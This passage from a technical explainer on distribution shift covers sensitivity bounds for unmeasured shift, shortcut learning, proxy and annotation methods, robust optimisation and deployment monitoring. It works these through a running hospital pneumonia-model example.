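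The order reverses because age mostly doesn't predict whether the model gets a given scan right. Average accuracy by age has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, a twelfth of the 26.4 points for the variation that age doesn't explain. An unmeasured shift that is small in standard units can therefore still lower accuracy by many points, which doesn't conflict with the earlier studies.

Dividing the 2.2 points that age contributes by the 2.2-point standard deviation of accuracy by age also gives 1.0. But if the recorded properties hardly predicted the outcome, both numbers would be near zero, and sampling error would dominate their ratio. The measure therefore uses the properties themselves. When the team tried measures without these two features, either the measured shift no longer limited the unmeasured one or the resulting intervals were much wider.

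### The test on 680 studies

The data come from two projects in which many laboratories followed the same procedures. The 36 sites in Many Labs 1 volunteered to repeat well-known findings, such as the effect of describing a choice as a gain or a loss. The Pipeline project tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 groups of participants. Its leader invited the laboratories because the original findings were expected to hold there. Together, the two projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, with records of participants' age, gender, education, income and political ideology.

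For each hypothesis, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler took every pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. Each method could use the source's full results, but in general only the recorded characteristics of the target's participants, to compute a 95% prediction interval for the effect the target site found. Nobody knows the true effect at any site, so the intervals also allow for the target's sampling error. A method's *coverage* is the share of pairs in which its interval contains the target's result. This share should be about 95%.

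| Method | Assumption about the target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Same population as the source | Coverage below 95% |
| Reweighting or similar adjustment | No conditional shift | Coverage below 95%, sometimes lower than with no adjustment |
| Worst-case bound | Conditional shift almost as large as the largest in the data | Reached 95%, with very wide intervals |
| New rule | Unmeasured shift no larger than the measured one | Reached 95% for most hypotheses, with much narrower intervals than the worst-case bound |
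| New rule, calibrated | Ratio of the two shifts similar to that in other experiments | Close to 95%, with intervals nearly as narrow as if the ratios had been known |

The team tried two standard adjustments: a doubly robust estimate and *entropy balancing*, which keeps the weights as even as possible while matching the target's averages. Neither reliably brought the source's result closer to the target's. The adjusted intervals could do worse than unadjusted ones because both methods treated the conditional shift as zero and so understated the remaining uncertainty.

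The new rule starts from the adjusted estimate and extends the interval on each side by the measured shift times the unexplained standard deviation. It needs no outcomes from the target. The team set the limit for the worst-case bound from the shifts that had actually occurred between the sites, which a real user would not know. Even with this advantage, the bound gave much wider intervals than the new rule, because it assumes that the whole shift goes in the most damaging direction.

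The calibrated version uses earlier experiments at the same sites. It calculates the ratio of unmeasured to measured shift in each experiment and applies the middle 95% of those ratios to the new experiment. A hospital group could do the same if it had already moved several models between its sites and later labelled some scans at each site. The number of source-target pairs overstates the evidence for either version, because each of the 36 sites in Many Labs 1 can appear in 70 pairs for a single hypothesis.

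### The random-shift model

*Beyond Reweighting* explains the pattern with a *random-shift model*. The model divides the source population into many equal pieces, each containing people who are alike in both recorded and unrecorded ways. It creates the target population by multiplying the size of each piece by an independently drawn random number with an average of one, then rescaling the total. The random numbers represent the many small accidents that make one laboratory's participants differ from another's, such as where the advertisement hung or which week the study ran.

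Let W be the random multiplier, M the number of pieces, and f any property, measured from its average in the source. The change in the average of f is roughly the average of (W − 1) × f over the pieces. Because the multipliers are independent, the variance of this change is Var(W) × Var(f) / M. In units of its own standard deviation, every property therefore moves by the same typical amount:

δ = √(Var(W) / M)

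With 100 pieces and multipliers of 0.5 or 1.5, each equally likely, δ is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. A property that half the population has would typically gain or lose 2.5 percentage points, and one that a fifth has would typically gain or lose 2 points. The calculation is the same whether or not anybody recorded the property, so a modeller can estimate δ from the recorded properties and use it to judge how far the unrecorded ones have probably moved.

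So far this makes the two shifts equally large. In an experiment, the conditional shift is usually smaller, because part of the variation in the data comes from the random assignment of treatment, which doesn't change between sites. Suppose a treatment makes 20% of people succeed who would otherwise fail, while 30% succeed and 50% fail regardless. Half of the participants get the treatment. An analyst can estimate its effect by scoring each success as +2 in the treated group and −2 in the control group, scoring each failure as 0, and averaging the scores. The average is 0.2.

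These scores have a variance of 1.56, but most of it comes from who got the treatment, and only the mix of the three kinds of people can shift. The effect is one for a fifth of people and zero for the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the recorded properties are unrelated to the effect, a random shift typically moves the average effect by δ × √0.16. Dividing by √1.56 gives an unmeasured shift of about 0.32δ, which is about a third of the typical measured shift when samples are large enough to ignore sampling error.

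If the measured and unmeasured shifts had the same typical size, the unmeasured shift would follow a bell curve and stay within the rule's limit only 68% of the time, even with many recorded properties. To reach 95%, its typical size has to be at most about half that of the measured shift. The good coverage in the replication projects is therefore probably due largely to the reduction from randomised treatment. The hospital gets no such reduction, because it is estimating an average accuracy and has no treatment to assign.

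Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler show that the random-shift model is also only one possible explanation. Models in which each site draws its characteristics at random can produce a similar pattern if recorded and unrecorded characteristics vary about equally.

### Applying the rule to the hospital

The hospital's measured shift is 1.0 and its unexplained standard deviation is 26.4 points, so the rule allows a residual bias of up to 26.4 points in either direction. The resulting accuracy range of 63.8% to 100% contains the true accuracy of 83.0%, but is far too wide for a hospital that needs to know whether accuracy is above 85%. Allowing error rates to double or halve gave a range of 80.4% to 95.1%.

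Even this wide range has little theoretical support, because age is the only recorded property. If the shifts in age and along the unmeasured axes had the same typical size, the unmeasured shift would be larger than the age shift half the time.

The range also depends on what else the files contain, even when the patients, scanners and model stay the same. Suppose both hospitals record 15 more properties that are unrelated to age and to the model's accuracy, and none of them has shifted. The measured shift falls to √(1/16) = 0.25, the allowance falls to 6.6 points, and the range becomes 83.6% to 96.8%, which excludes the true accuracy. With only three such properties, the allowance is 13.2 points and the range contains the true accuracy.

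The change in ages is also too large to be the kind of accident the model describes. With 100 pieces, a δ of 1.0 would need multipliers with a standard deviation of 10. The second hospital serves an older population, which is weak evidence about its scanners.

The reverse case is more dangerous. Suppose both hospitals treat patients of the same ages, but the second has bought many more portable machines, a change that isn't measured. The share of scans from portable machines rises from 10% to 50%, and accuracy falls from 92.4% to 86.0%. If each hospital supplies 1,000 scans, chance differences in age typically produce a measured shift of about 0.045. The rule would then allow for a bias of 1.2 points, but the actual bias is 6.4 points.

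### Deliberate and local causes

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler limit their claims to settings like these replication projects, where researchers try to keep everything the same and the remaining differences are unintended. They exclude studies that deliberately change the experimental procedure, or that recruit students at one site and middle-aged people at another. If researchers choose participants so that the recorded characteristics match exactly, the measured shift is zero by design and can't be used to predict the unmeasured shift. The paper recommends a worst-case analysis in that case.

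They did test one departure from these conditions, using data on four hypotheses that Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues had collected from 13 groups of participants chosen to be different. The measured shift still exceeded the unmeasured one in most pairs, by a wider margin than before, so the rule's intervals were valid but much wider than necessary. Calibrating the ratio on some of the groups made the intervals for the others much narrower.

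A likely reason is that researchers who want variety select on characteristics they can see. This inflates the measured shift and makes the rule too cautious. The scanner purchase has the opposite effect, and none of the three datasets tests that kind of cause.

Some causes act on a whole site and never appear in the records of individuals. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) gives the example of local economic and political conditions, which can change a treatment's effect among people with identical characteristics. A hospital's routine for calibrating its scanners is another such cause. Data from several sites may not be enough to measure the effects of these causes. The paper's example has six sites, but scholars have proposed more than six site-level variables that might matter, so the data can only narrow each variable's effect to a range.

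When errors share a direction, that is also evidence that they aren't just small independent accidents. Most 2020 US polls missed in the same direction. Distrust of pollsters among one candidate's supporters could cause this while barely changing the ages or education of the people who respond. The direction has changed between elections, so it may be more reasonable to treat the error that all polls share in a given year as random than to treat each poll's error as independent.

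### Combining systematic and random shifts

A hospital with older patients probably has both systematic and random shifts. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, by Jin and Rothenhäusler, models the target as a systematic change in a few known axes followed by random shifts in everything else. The method reweights on the systematic axes and treats the random part as extra uncertainty. It estimates δ from the remaining recorded properties, choosing the value at which sampling error and random shifts together would produce differences about as large as those observed. A property that has moved much further than this may belong with the systematic axes.

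Suppose the hospital's 15 other properties had typically shifted by 0.1 standard deviations beyond sampling error. The method would reweight on age and set δ to 0.1. At the target's ages, the unexplained standard deviation is 29.6 points. The 95% range from the random shift alone is therefore 90.2% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.1 × 29.6 = 5.8 points, or 84.4% to 96.0%. That range is narrow enough to be useful but excludes the true 83.0%. The share of portable scans rose by 0.4, or 1.3 standard deviations, which is 13 times the typical shift in the recorded properties.

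The same δ limits how informative the source data can be. Under a purely random shift, n source cases are as informative about the target's average as 1 / (1/n + δ²) labelled cases from the target itself. With a δ of 0.1, 1,000 source cases are equivalent to about 91 target cases, and no number of source cases is equivalent to more than 100. Meng's identity gives a similar conversion for surveys, but it requires knowing the true answer. The conversion here uses only recorded properties, but it assumes that the unrecorded ones shift in the same way.

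If the target supplies only a few unlabelled cases, their mix of properties is itself uncertain. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore predict the outcome for both source and target cases and take a weighted average of the two sets of predictions. In the purely random version, the source's predictions get a weight of

(1/n_t) / (1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t)

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of source and target cases. With 1,000 source cases and a δ of 0.1, this weight is 65% if the target supplies 50 cases and 8% if it supplies 1,000. They prove that under this model the method has a lower variance than reweighting to match the target exactly, because exact matching also chases random differences that need no correction.

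*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses the random-shift model to rank possible data sources, and *Nonparametric Regression for Random Unbiased Perturbations* (2025) extends it to flexible regression models. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) applies it to prediction across stores and includes a plot for checking the model. If the model holds, the standardised differences between two stores should follow a bell curve wider than sampling error alone would produce. A modeller can make the same plot for two hospitals, though the plot can show only the properties that the hospitals record.

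Jin and Rothenhäusler compared their methods with standard adjustments on three datasets. On the Pipeline data, their method for purely random shifts cut the typical error by up to 40% for one hypothesis, and its intervals had reliable coverage. In the hardest test, they used census data on incomes in one US state to estimate the share of people in another state who earn over $50,000. Their methods again had smaller errors than the standard ones, but their intervals missed the true share too often for several target states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

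The samples from each state are large, so sampling error did little to widen the intervals, and coverage depended mainly on whether δ was right. Jin and Rothenhäusler's model uses one δ for both the recorded characteristics and incomes, but they acknowledge that incomes may have shifted more. They suggest repeating the analysis with a larger δ for the outcome. The user would have to choose how much larger, and that amount is again a sensitivity parameter.

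## Training a model when only some axes are known

Most of the methods so far estimate how well a finished model will do in the target. A modeller can also train the model so that a shift does less harm. This has the same problem as reweighting on age alone, because correcting for the known axes can make the model more vulnerable to shifts along the others.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

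A *shortcut* is a property that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for testing models on two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the model has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training images. For example, an alley or a fireplug matches a sedan, and a forest road or a cow matches a truck. The two match independently, so both mislead in only 0.25% of the training images.

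The team then gave several training methods a label for each image's background but none for its object. One method, domain-independent training, learns a separate final classifier for each kind of background. The table compares this method with ordinary training of the same network.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained with background labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.8% | 94.7% |
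| Only the background misleads | 83.2% | 96.9% |
| Only the object misleads | 86.5% | 67.7% |
| Both mislead | 29.3% | 69.5% |

A misleading background no longer lowers accuracy, but the drop in accuracy from a misleading object grows from 11.3 to 27.0 points. All four methods that used labels for one shortcut showed this pattern, whichever shortcut was labelled, and the drop from the unlabelled shortcut grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9.

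Li and colleagues leave a theory of this effect to future work, but a simple account fits their figures. Suppose the model adds up evidence, with 3 points from the car itself and 2 each from the background and the object. If only the object misleads, the right answer gets 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 points. If both mislead, it gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the model is usually wrong. Without the background, both totals become 3 − 2 = 1, so the model is usually right in both cases, but by a narrower margin than when only the object misled it. In the last two rows of the table, the figures with background labels are likewise almost equal and lie between the two original figures.

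On this account, the background had been hiding the harm that the object could do, and the model needn't give the object any more weight than before. Training may also move weight onto the object, because a network that can't use the background has to reduce its error with whatever else is easy to learn. Some methods also have less data for learning about the car. One of the four discards images until every group is equally common. It keeps about a tenth of the images when it balances one shortcut and about 1% when it balances both. With labels for both shortcuts, its accuracy on the training mix was only 71%.

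The value of the partial fix depends on the target. In the table, it loses 19 points if only the objects are misleading and gains 40 if both cues are. A hospital could face the same choice if signs of old age and the grain of portable scans were both correlated with pneumonia in its training data. Balancing the data on age would leave the grain as a shortcut. If portable scans then became common among healthier patients, the model would have no age cue to offset that shortcut.

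Other methods try to infer the shortcuts from what a briefly trained first model has learned. This works badly with two shortcuts because the network learns them at different times. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, its answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of balanced images and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When the first model was trained for one pass, one such method, EIIL, reduced the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the accuracy lost to misleading objects to 24.7 points. With two passes, the losses were 21.5 and 6.8 points, so the extra pass changed which shortcut the method made worse.

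The team also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models tested, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, all from 2022 or earlier, were also affected, but less so.

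The evidence for amplification is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. For example, training on images with altered textures increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the difference is three images. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, is a clearer case. One version lost 20 points on unusual renderings of objects, such as paintings, while an ordinary model of the same design lost 50. But when the backgrounds changed, the SWAG model lost 10.4 points and the ordinary model lost 5.4.

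Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, starts from a list of shortcut types. For each type, it creates altered training images, for instance by swapping backgrounds between urban and country cars, and trains a separate final layer on them. Another small classifier predicts which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 5.9 points when both cues were misleading, compared with 69.2 for ordinary training. On ImageNet, the accuracy drop from the watermark shrank from 25.4 points to 6.2. The drops from changed textures and backgrounds also shrank, although those from textures stayed above 50 points.

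The method doesn't require knowing which images contain a shortcut, but someone must have thought of each type of shortcut. Nobody could have listed the watermark, for example, before the team noticed it.

### Asking people for the missing variable

Another option is to collect the missing property after the dataset has been built. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, the source of the earlier example about smoking and heart disease, uses paid annotators for this. An annotator sees a training case with its correct label and writes down what else might explain the label. For an underweight patient with heart disease, the annotator might write "smoking".

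Software converts the answers into numbers, so that similar answers are close together. Training then minimises the model's error on the worst-off group above a chosen size. Cases in a group have similar recorded features and similar annotations. The finished model uses only the recorded features, so nobody has to annotate cases in the target. The method assumes covariate shift for the features and the missing property together.

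Annotators have to see the label because a guess based only on the recorded features adds no information. The paper illustrates this with a simulated pregnancy test. Patients' own reports are usually accurate in most of the training sets, but 80% of the adolescents in the target misreport. When the training data recorded which patients had told the truth, the method relied more on a noisy but dependable clinical measurement. Guesses about truthfulness that ignored the outcome did not help.

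In an experiment with real annotators, a simple classifier learned to recognize handwritten digits from 4,000 images, a tenth of them rotated and a tenth partly covered. The annotators weren't told which changes to look for. In the target data, every digit was upside down. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% with the annotations and 52% with the true transformations. Shuffling the annotations between images removed the gain.

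In the second experiment, a model predicted whether a police stop in New York led to an arrest. Most of the training stops were in Manhattan, and the target was Brooklyn. Annotations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, even though the annotators mostly wrote about factors such as racism and officers' judgement, not location. As a check, the researchers tried to predict where each stop took place. The recorded features gave 61.3% accuracy, and adding the annotations raised it to 64.8%. Adding only the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. The annotators had seen that outcome, so their answers may have passed on information already in the data.

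Annotation would be useful to the hospital if a radiographer could often recognise a portable scan. The hospital could then train the model to do well on portable scans before anyone knew that the second hospital used more of them.

### Recovering a hidden variable through proxies

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing variable, but the source data contain indirect evidence of it. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) consider hidden groups whose sizes differ between source and target, while the data distribution within each group stays the same.

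Suppose first that the source records the groups. Frail patients make up 10% of it, and the groups differ as follows.

| | Frail patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that show a shadow | 50% | 20% |
| Patients with pneumonia, if there is a shadow | 40% | 80% |

At the source, 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23% of scans show a shadow, and 71% of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia. The target scans are all unlabelled, and 35% of them show a shadow. If q is the share of target patients who are frail, then 50q + 20(1 − q) = 35, so q = 0.5. Out of every 100 target patients, 25 frail patients and 10 others therefore have a shadow, and (25 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8) / 35 = 51% of those 35 have pneumonia.

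The general formula, with p for the source, q for the target and u for the hidden group, is

q(y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(y | x, u) × p(u | x) × q(u) / p(u)

Unlabelled data can reveal this conditional shift only because the method assumes that the whole shift comes from a change in group sizes.

If the source doesn't record the groups either, the method needs two other variables there. A *proxy*, w, is a noisy sign of the group, as a patient's region can be for income. A *concept*, c, is a summary through which the features affect the outcome, such as a doctor's note on the presence and spread of an infection. Among source patients with the same concept value, the features and the proxy are related only through the hidden group. The modeller makes a table A of how often each feature value occurs with each proxy value, and a table B that counts only the patients with a given outcome. As matrices,

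A = F D G and B = F D Λ G, so A⁻¹B = G⁻¹ Λ G

F contains the feature frequencies in each hidden group, D the group sizes, G the proxy frequencies in each group, and Λ the outcome rate in each group. A standard eigenvalue calculation on A⁻¹B recovers G and Λ. It doesn't show which group is the frail one, but that doesn't matter because the formula sums over all the groups.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The hidden groups can't outnumber the values of the feature or the proxy, and every group in the target must occur in the source. The proxy must be linked to the other variables only through the group. If patients in one region also get worse care, region affects the outcome directly and the method fails. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that modellers typically can't test these assumptions, because the group is hidden.

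The evidence comes from simulations, including one in which a hidden group made up 10% of the source data and 90% of the target data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Score in the target |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.69 |
| Reweighting on the features | 0.33 |
| Proxy method, using a neural network | 0.81 |
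| Same adjustment with the hidden group recorded in the source | 0.92 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.92 |

The neural network replaces the eigenvalue calculation, which becomes impractical with many variables. When the proxy was very noisy, a version based on that calculation did worse than no adaptation.

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) notes that proxy methods often need further assumptions about how informative the proxies are. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) relaxes one of these assumptions. For example, if frail patients and smokers live in the same regions, a patient's address doesn't distinguish the two groups. The method treats such groups as one class and works with the mix of classes. It had smaller errors than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

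### Learning from pairs of examples

A hospital with both types of scanner could scan some patients twice, once on each. The two images have the same correct answer, so the modeller can penalise the model whenever its outputs for them differ.

In a linear model, this works by limiting the weights. Suppose moving a patient to the portable scanner raises the image's graininess by 2 units and lowers its contrast by 1. If the model's weights on these features are w₁ and w₂, its output stays the same when 2w₁ − w₂ = 0. Weights of 1 and 2 satisfy this, so the model can still use the combination of graininess and contrast that the scanner doesn't affect. Nobody has to name or measure what the scanner changes, so pairs are useful for unmodelled axes. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* cites work by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, who used several images that differed only in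 style to protect a model against unobserved changes in style.

Pairs protect only against differences that occur within them. The frailest patients may be unable to reach the fixed scanner, so the hospital would have no pairs for them. Invariance can also discard useful information. If doctors everywhere use portable scanners for sicker patients, the type of scanner helps predict who has pneumonia.

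Learning several invariances at once can also be hard. In one of their ImageNet tests, Li and colleagues trained a single final layer to give consistent answers for original images and versions with altered watermarks, textures and backgrounds. The loss from watermarks fell from 25.4 points to 7.3, but the loss from changed backgrounds rose from 5.2 to 5.4. Last Layer Ensemble, which gives each alteration its own final layer, reduced the background loss to 3.8.

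### Preparing for the worst case

A modeller who has no annotations, proxies or pairs can also prepare for a range of possible targets. Training against the omitted-variable bound does this by limiting the strength of the missing variables. *Distributionally robust optimisation* instead looks for the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible target distributions. The set often contains every distribution within some radius r of the source. One common measure of distance is the average amount by which cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every patient were five years older, and nothing else changed, the distance would be five years.

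The radius r is hard to choose. If it is too small, the target may lie outside the set, and if it is too large, the model loses accuracy by guarding against shifts that never happen. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the user misjudges the shift. It compares distributionally robust optimisation with *robust satisficing*, in which the user chooses an acceptable loss at the source instead of a radius. Robust satisficing then finds the decision whose loss above that level grows most slowly as the data move away from the source.

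They derive an upper limit on each method's loss in the target, compared with the best possible decision there. Leaving out sampling error and a term that all three methods share, the limits are:

| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance from source to target | None |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | L × distance from the target to the nearest distribution in the set | Grows with r |
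| Robust satisficing | k × distance from source to target | ε |

L is the fastest rate at which the loss can grow with distance, k ≤ L is the rate that robust satisficing achieves, and ε is the extra loss that the user accepts at the source.

A small example from the paper shows the trade-off. The user chooses x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|, where z is always 1 in the source. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which gives a source loss of 0. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.5 chooses x = 0.5, which gives a source loss of 0.5. If z rises to 3 in the target, the loss from ordinary training rises to 2, while the loss from robust satisficing stays at 0.5. Distributionally robust optimisation with any r below 1 also chooses x = 1, so it does no better than ordinary training, even though its upper limit has a different form. Comparing the limits is therefore only a rough guide to which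 method will do better.

If the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the limits favour distributionally robust optimisation, because the user can set r to that size. In simulated stocking decisions where only the size was known, robust satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training.

If the user knows the direction of the shift but underestimates its size, robust satisficing can be better than distributionally robust optimisation. Its shift cost is lower whenever the assumed size is at most 1 − k / L times the true size. For example, if k is 40% of L, this holds when the user assumes at most 60% of the true shift. If the user assumes the true size or more, the target lies inside the set and the shift cost of distributionally robust optimisation is zero, but its cost of protection keeps growing with r.

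Li, Mao and colleagues compared robust satisficing with distributionally robust optimisation on ten simulated stores that order stock before they know the demand, then pay more for emergency orders if they run short. Demand was higher in the target than in the source. When the user greatly underestimated the increase, robust satisficing had the lower total cost. When the user overestimated it and stock was cheap, distributionally robust optimisation ordered so much that it did worse than both robust satisficing and ordinary training, though it could beat robust satisficing when stock was expensive. Assuming a large shift as a precaution can therefore cost more than ignoring the shift, at least in inventory problems, the only kind they tested.

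### Shifts in directions that the training data never showed

A modeller with data from several hospitals can see how those hospitals differ and prepare for larger differences of the same kind. Those differences give no information about properties that are the same at every hospital. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2024) derives, for linear models, the best protection any method can offer in this case.

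If hidden causes affect both the inputs and the outcome, an ordinary regression may give the wrong coefficients. When an input shifts between the training settings independently of those causes, the resulting change in outcomes determines its true coefficient. The coefficient of an input that never shifts remains unknown.

Suppose such an input rises by a in the target. Its true coefficient lies between −C and C, and the model gives the input a weight of b. The shift can add as much as (C + |b|)² × a² to the squared error. If C is 1 and b is 0.5, that is 2.25a², compared with a² if b is 0. Using the input may still be worthwhile when the shift is small, because it helps to predict ordinary cases. As the possible shift grows, the best model gives the input less weight, and eventually none.

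Even the best model's worst-case error keeps growing with the size of an unseen shift, because the unknown coefficient still affects the outcome. Its error levels off for shifts in directions that the training data show. The calculation needs a value for C and a limit on the unseen shift, and the training data can't supply either.

Kostin and colleagues tested their method on the activity of 28 genes, predicting each one from three others. The training data combined normal cells with cells in which researchers had switched off one of the three predictors. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, two methods designed for shifts like those in training did best. When a third of the test cells had a different gene switched off, both did worse than ordinary regression. They fell further behind Kostin's method as that share grew. As in UrbanCars, protecting the models against known changes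 made them more vulnerable to a new one.

### Why ordinary training often does as well

Ordinary training, which pools all the data and minimises the average error, often matches methods designed for distribution shift. In a benchmark of 16 tabular datasets, Nastl and Hardt found that models did better in new settings with every available variable than with only the likely causes of the outcome. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues attribute both findings to hidden confounding.

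Many specialised methods look for a relation between inputs and outcome that holds in every training setting. If a hidden cause affects both and its distribution changes between settings, the recorded variables may have no such relation. Suppose a health score rises by 1 point for each extra hour of weekly exercise, but people in a polluted town score 3 points lower for the same amount of exercise and also exercise an hour more on average. The polluted town's average score is then 2 points lower, so a model trained on pooled data from both towns could estimate that exercise is harmful. Giving the model each town's average hours of exercise lets it distinguish the towns and recover the correct relation. Other variables that carry information about pollution would also help, even if they have no effect on health.

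Reddy and colleagues tested several methods on public tabular data. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, averaged 77.0% accuracy in new settings, while three specialised methods averaged 72.3%, 64.9% and 63.1%. Each figure is an average over five random choices of the method's tuning settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning.

The results also give only limited support for using every variable. XGBoost's accuracy in new settings rose from 69.9% with the clearest causes to 76.7% when the researchers added variables that were arguably causes, but only to 77.0% when they added all the rest. For three of the five methods, adding the rest slightly lowered accuracy.

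The case that hidden confounding is responsible is weaker still. Reddy and colleagues infer it from differences across settings in the inputs, the outcomes, and the relation between them, but several unrelated changes could produce the same pattern. Their measure of conditional shift can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no outcome, yet they report a value of 2.1 for whether a household receives food stamps. The proof of their main formula assumes that one difference between two information measures is at least zero and that another is at most zero. These two differences are always equal, so the formula holds only when both are zero.

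Their practical advice doesn't depend on the formula. Adding a variable can help, as education did in Cai and colleagues' census test. But it can also give the model a harmful shortcut, like the watermark that carried information about cartons in ImageNet's training data. A useful proxy and a harmful shortcut can look identical in the source data, so the modeller has to judge whether the variable will keep the same relation to the outcome, or to its hidden cause, in the target.

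The right choice among these methods depends on what the modeller does know.

| What the modeller has | Suitable choice | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A list of likely shortcuts, but no labels for them | Altered training images with Last Layer Ensemble | The list includes every shortcut that matters |
| People who can guess the missing property from a case and its label | Annotation of the training data | Their guesses reflect the real property |
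| A noisy record of a hidden group, and a concept that links features to outcomes | Proxy method | Only the group sizes change |
| The same cases recorded under different conditions | Training on pairs | The pairs contain the differences that will occur in the target |
| A limit on the strength of the missing variables | Training against the omitted-variable bound | The limit is realistic |
| The size of the shift, but not its direction | Distributionally robust optimisation | The size is about right |
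| The direction of the shift, but perhaps a large underestimate of its size | Robust satisficing | Results from inventory problems carry over |
| Several training settings that don't show every possible shift | The method of Kostin and colleagues | The relation is roughly linear and the limits on the unseen part are realistic |
| Many recorded variables, but no information about the shift | Ordinary training on the variables likely to stay reliable | Their relation to the outcome holds in the target |

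## Deciding whether to deploy and what to monitor

Even if the pneumonia model was trained carefully, the second hospital still has to decide whether to use it and how to notice if it stops working. An estimate of 90.2% is not enough for that decision, because it leaves out the conditions under which it holds. The estimate should be stated with the setting, the axes the modeller corrected for, and the limit assumed for everything else, so that a reader who doubts it can see which part to dispute. For example, on this year's chest scans at the second hospital, after correction for age, the model is between 80.4% and 95.1% accurate, provided that error rates among patients of the same age have at most doubled or halved.

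Engineers of self-driving vehicles write claims in a similar form. They describe an *operational design domain*, the conditions they designed the system for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that safety claims hold only within this domain. A sign reader built for European roads may fail on Chinese signs, which are outside its domain, but it may also fail on a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but appeared in few training images. People describe a domain by the differences they know about, so "adult chest scans" would include portable scans even if nobody had thought about scanners.

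### Why success in one setting does not certify the next

Suppose 60% of patients in every department of the second hospital are 65 or over, and a share q of a department's scans comes from portable machines. The model's true accuracy in that department is 0.92 − 0.18q. The age-corrected estimate is 0.902 for every department, so it is too high by 0.18 × (q − 0.1).

| Department | Portable scans | Estimate | True accuracy | Error |
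|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 10% | 90.2% | 90.2% | None |
| General wards | 50% | 90.2% | 83.0% | 7.2 points too high |
| Intensive care | 90% | 90.2% | 75.8% | 14.4 points too high |

The hospital could start in the clinic, label thousands of scans and confirm the estimate almost exactly. If it then extended the model to intensive care, the error rate would be about two and a half times as high. A monitor that tracked only age would give no warning, because the ages are the same in all three departments.

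In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) call a single test at a new site a snapshot. They describe a real model with a similar weakness, which predicted hip fractures from X-rays. Its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner and on hospital processes such as the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have relied heavily on how the hospital handled each patient, which could differ at the next hospital even if the patients were similar.

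Testing a model at many sites gives a better idea of how it will perform at a new one. Researchers tested one model of Covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice the predicted number. Both intervals depend on the new hospital being similar to the earlier ones, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that even dozens of good results can't guarantee a good result at the next site.

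### Stress-testing the named axes

Before collecting anything from the target, the modeller can work out how much performance would suffer if the named axes shifted in the most damaging way. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give a method that needs only source data:

1. Choose the properties that might shift, and list what the frequency of each one depends on.
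2. Write each frequency as log-odds and add an adjustable amount, δ. A δ of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.
3. Set a limit on the size of δ.
4. Find the shift within that limit that gives the worst performance.

Reweighting can estimate the performance for any one δ, but the estimates become noisy when the weights are large, and searching through them is slow. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the model's average loss by a curve:

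loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + Gδ + ½Hδ²

For a single property, G is the average covariance between the property and the loss among cases that match on whatever the property depends on. H is the same average covariance, but with the property replaced by its squared distance from its expected value. The modeller can estimate both without any weights.

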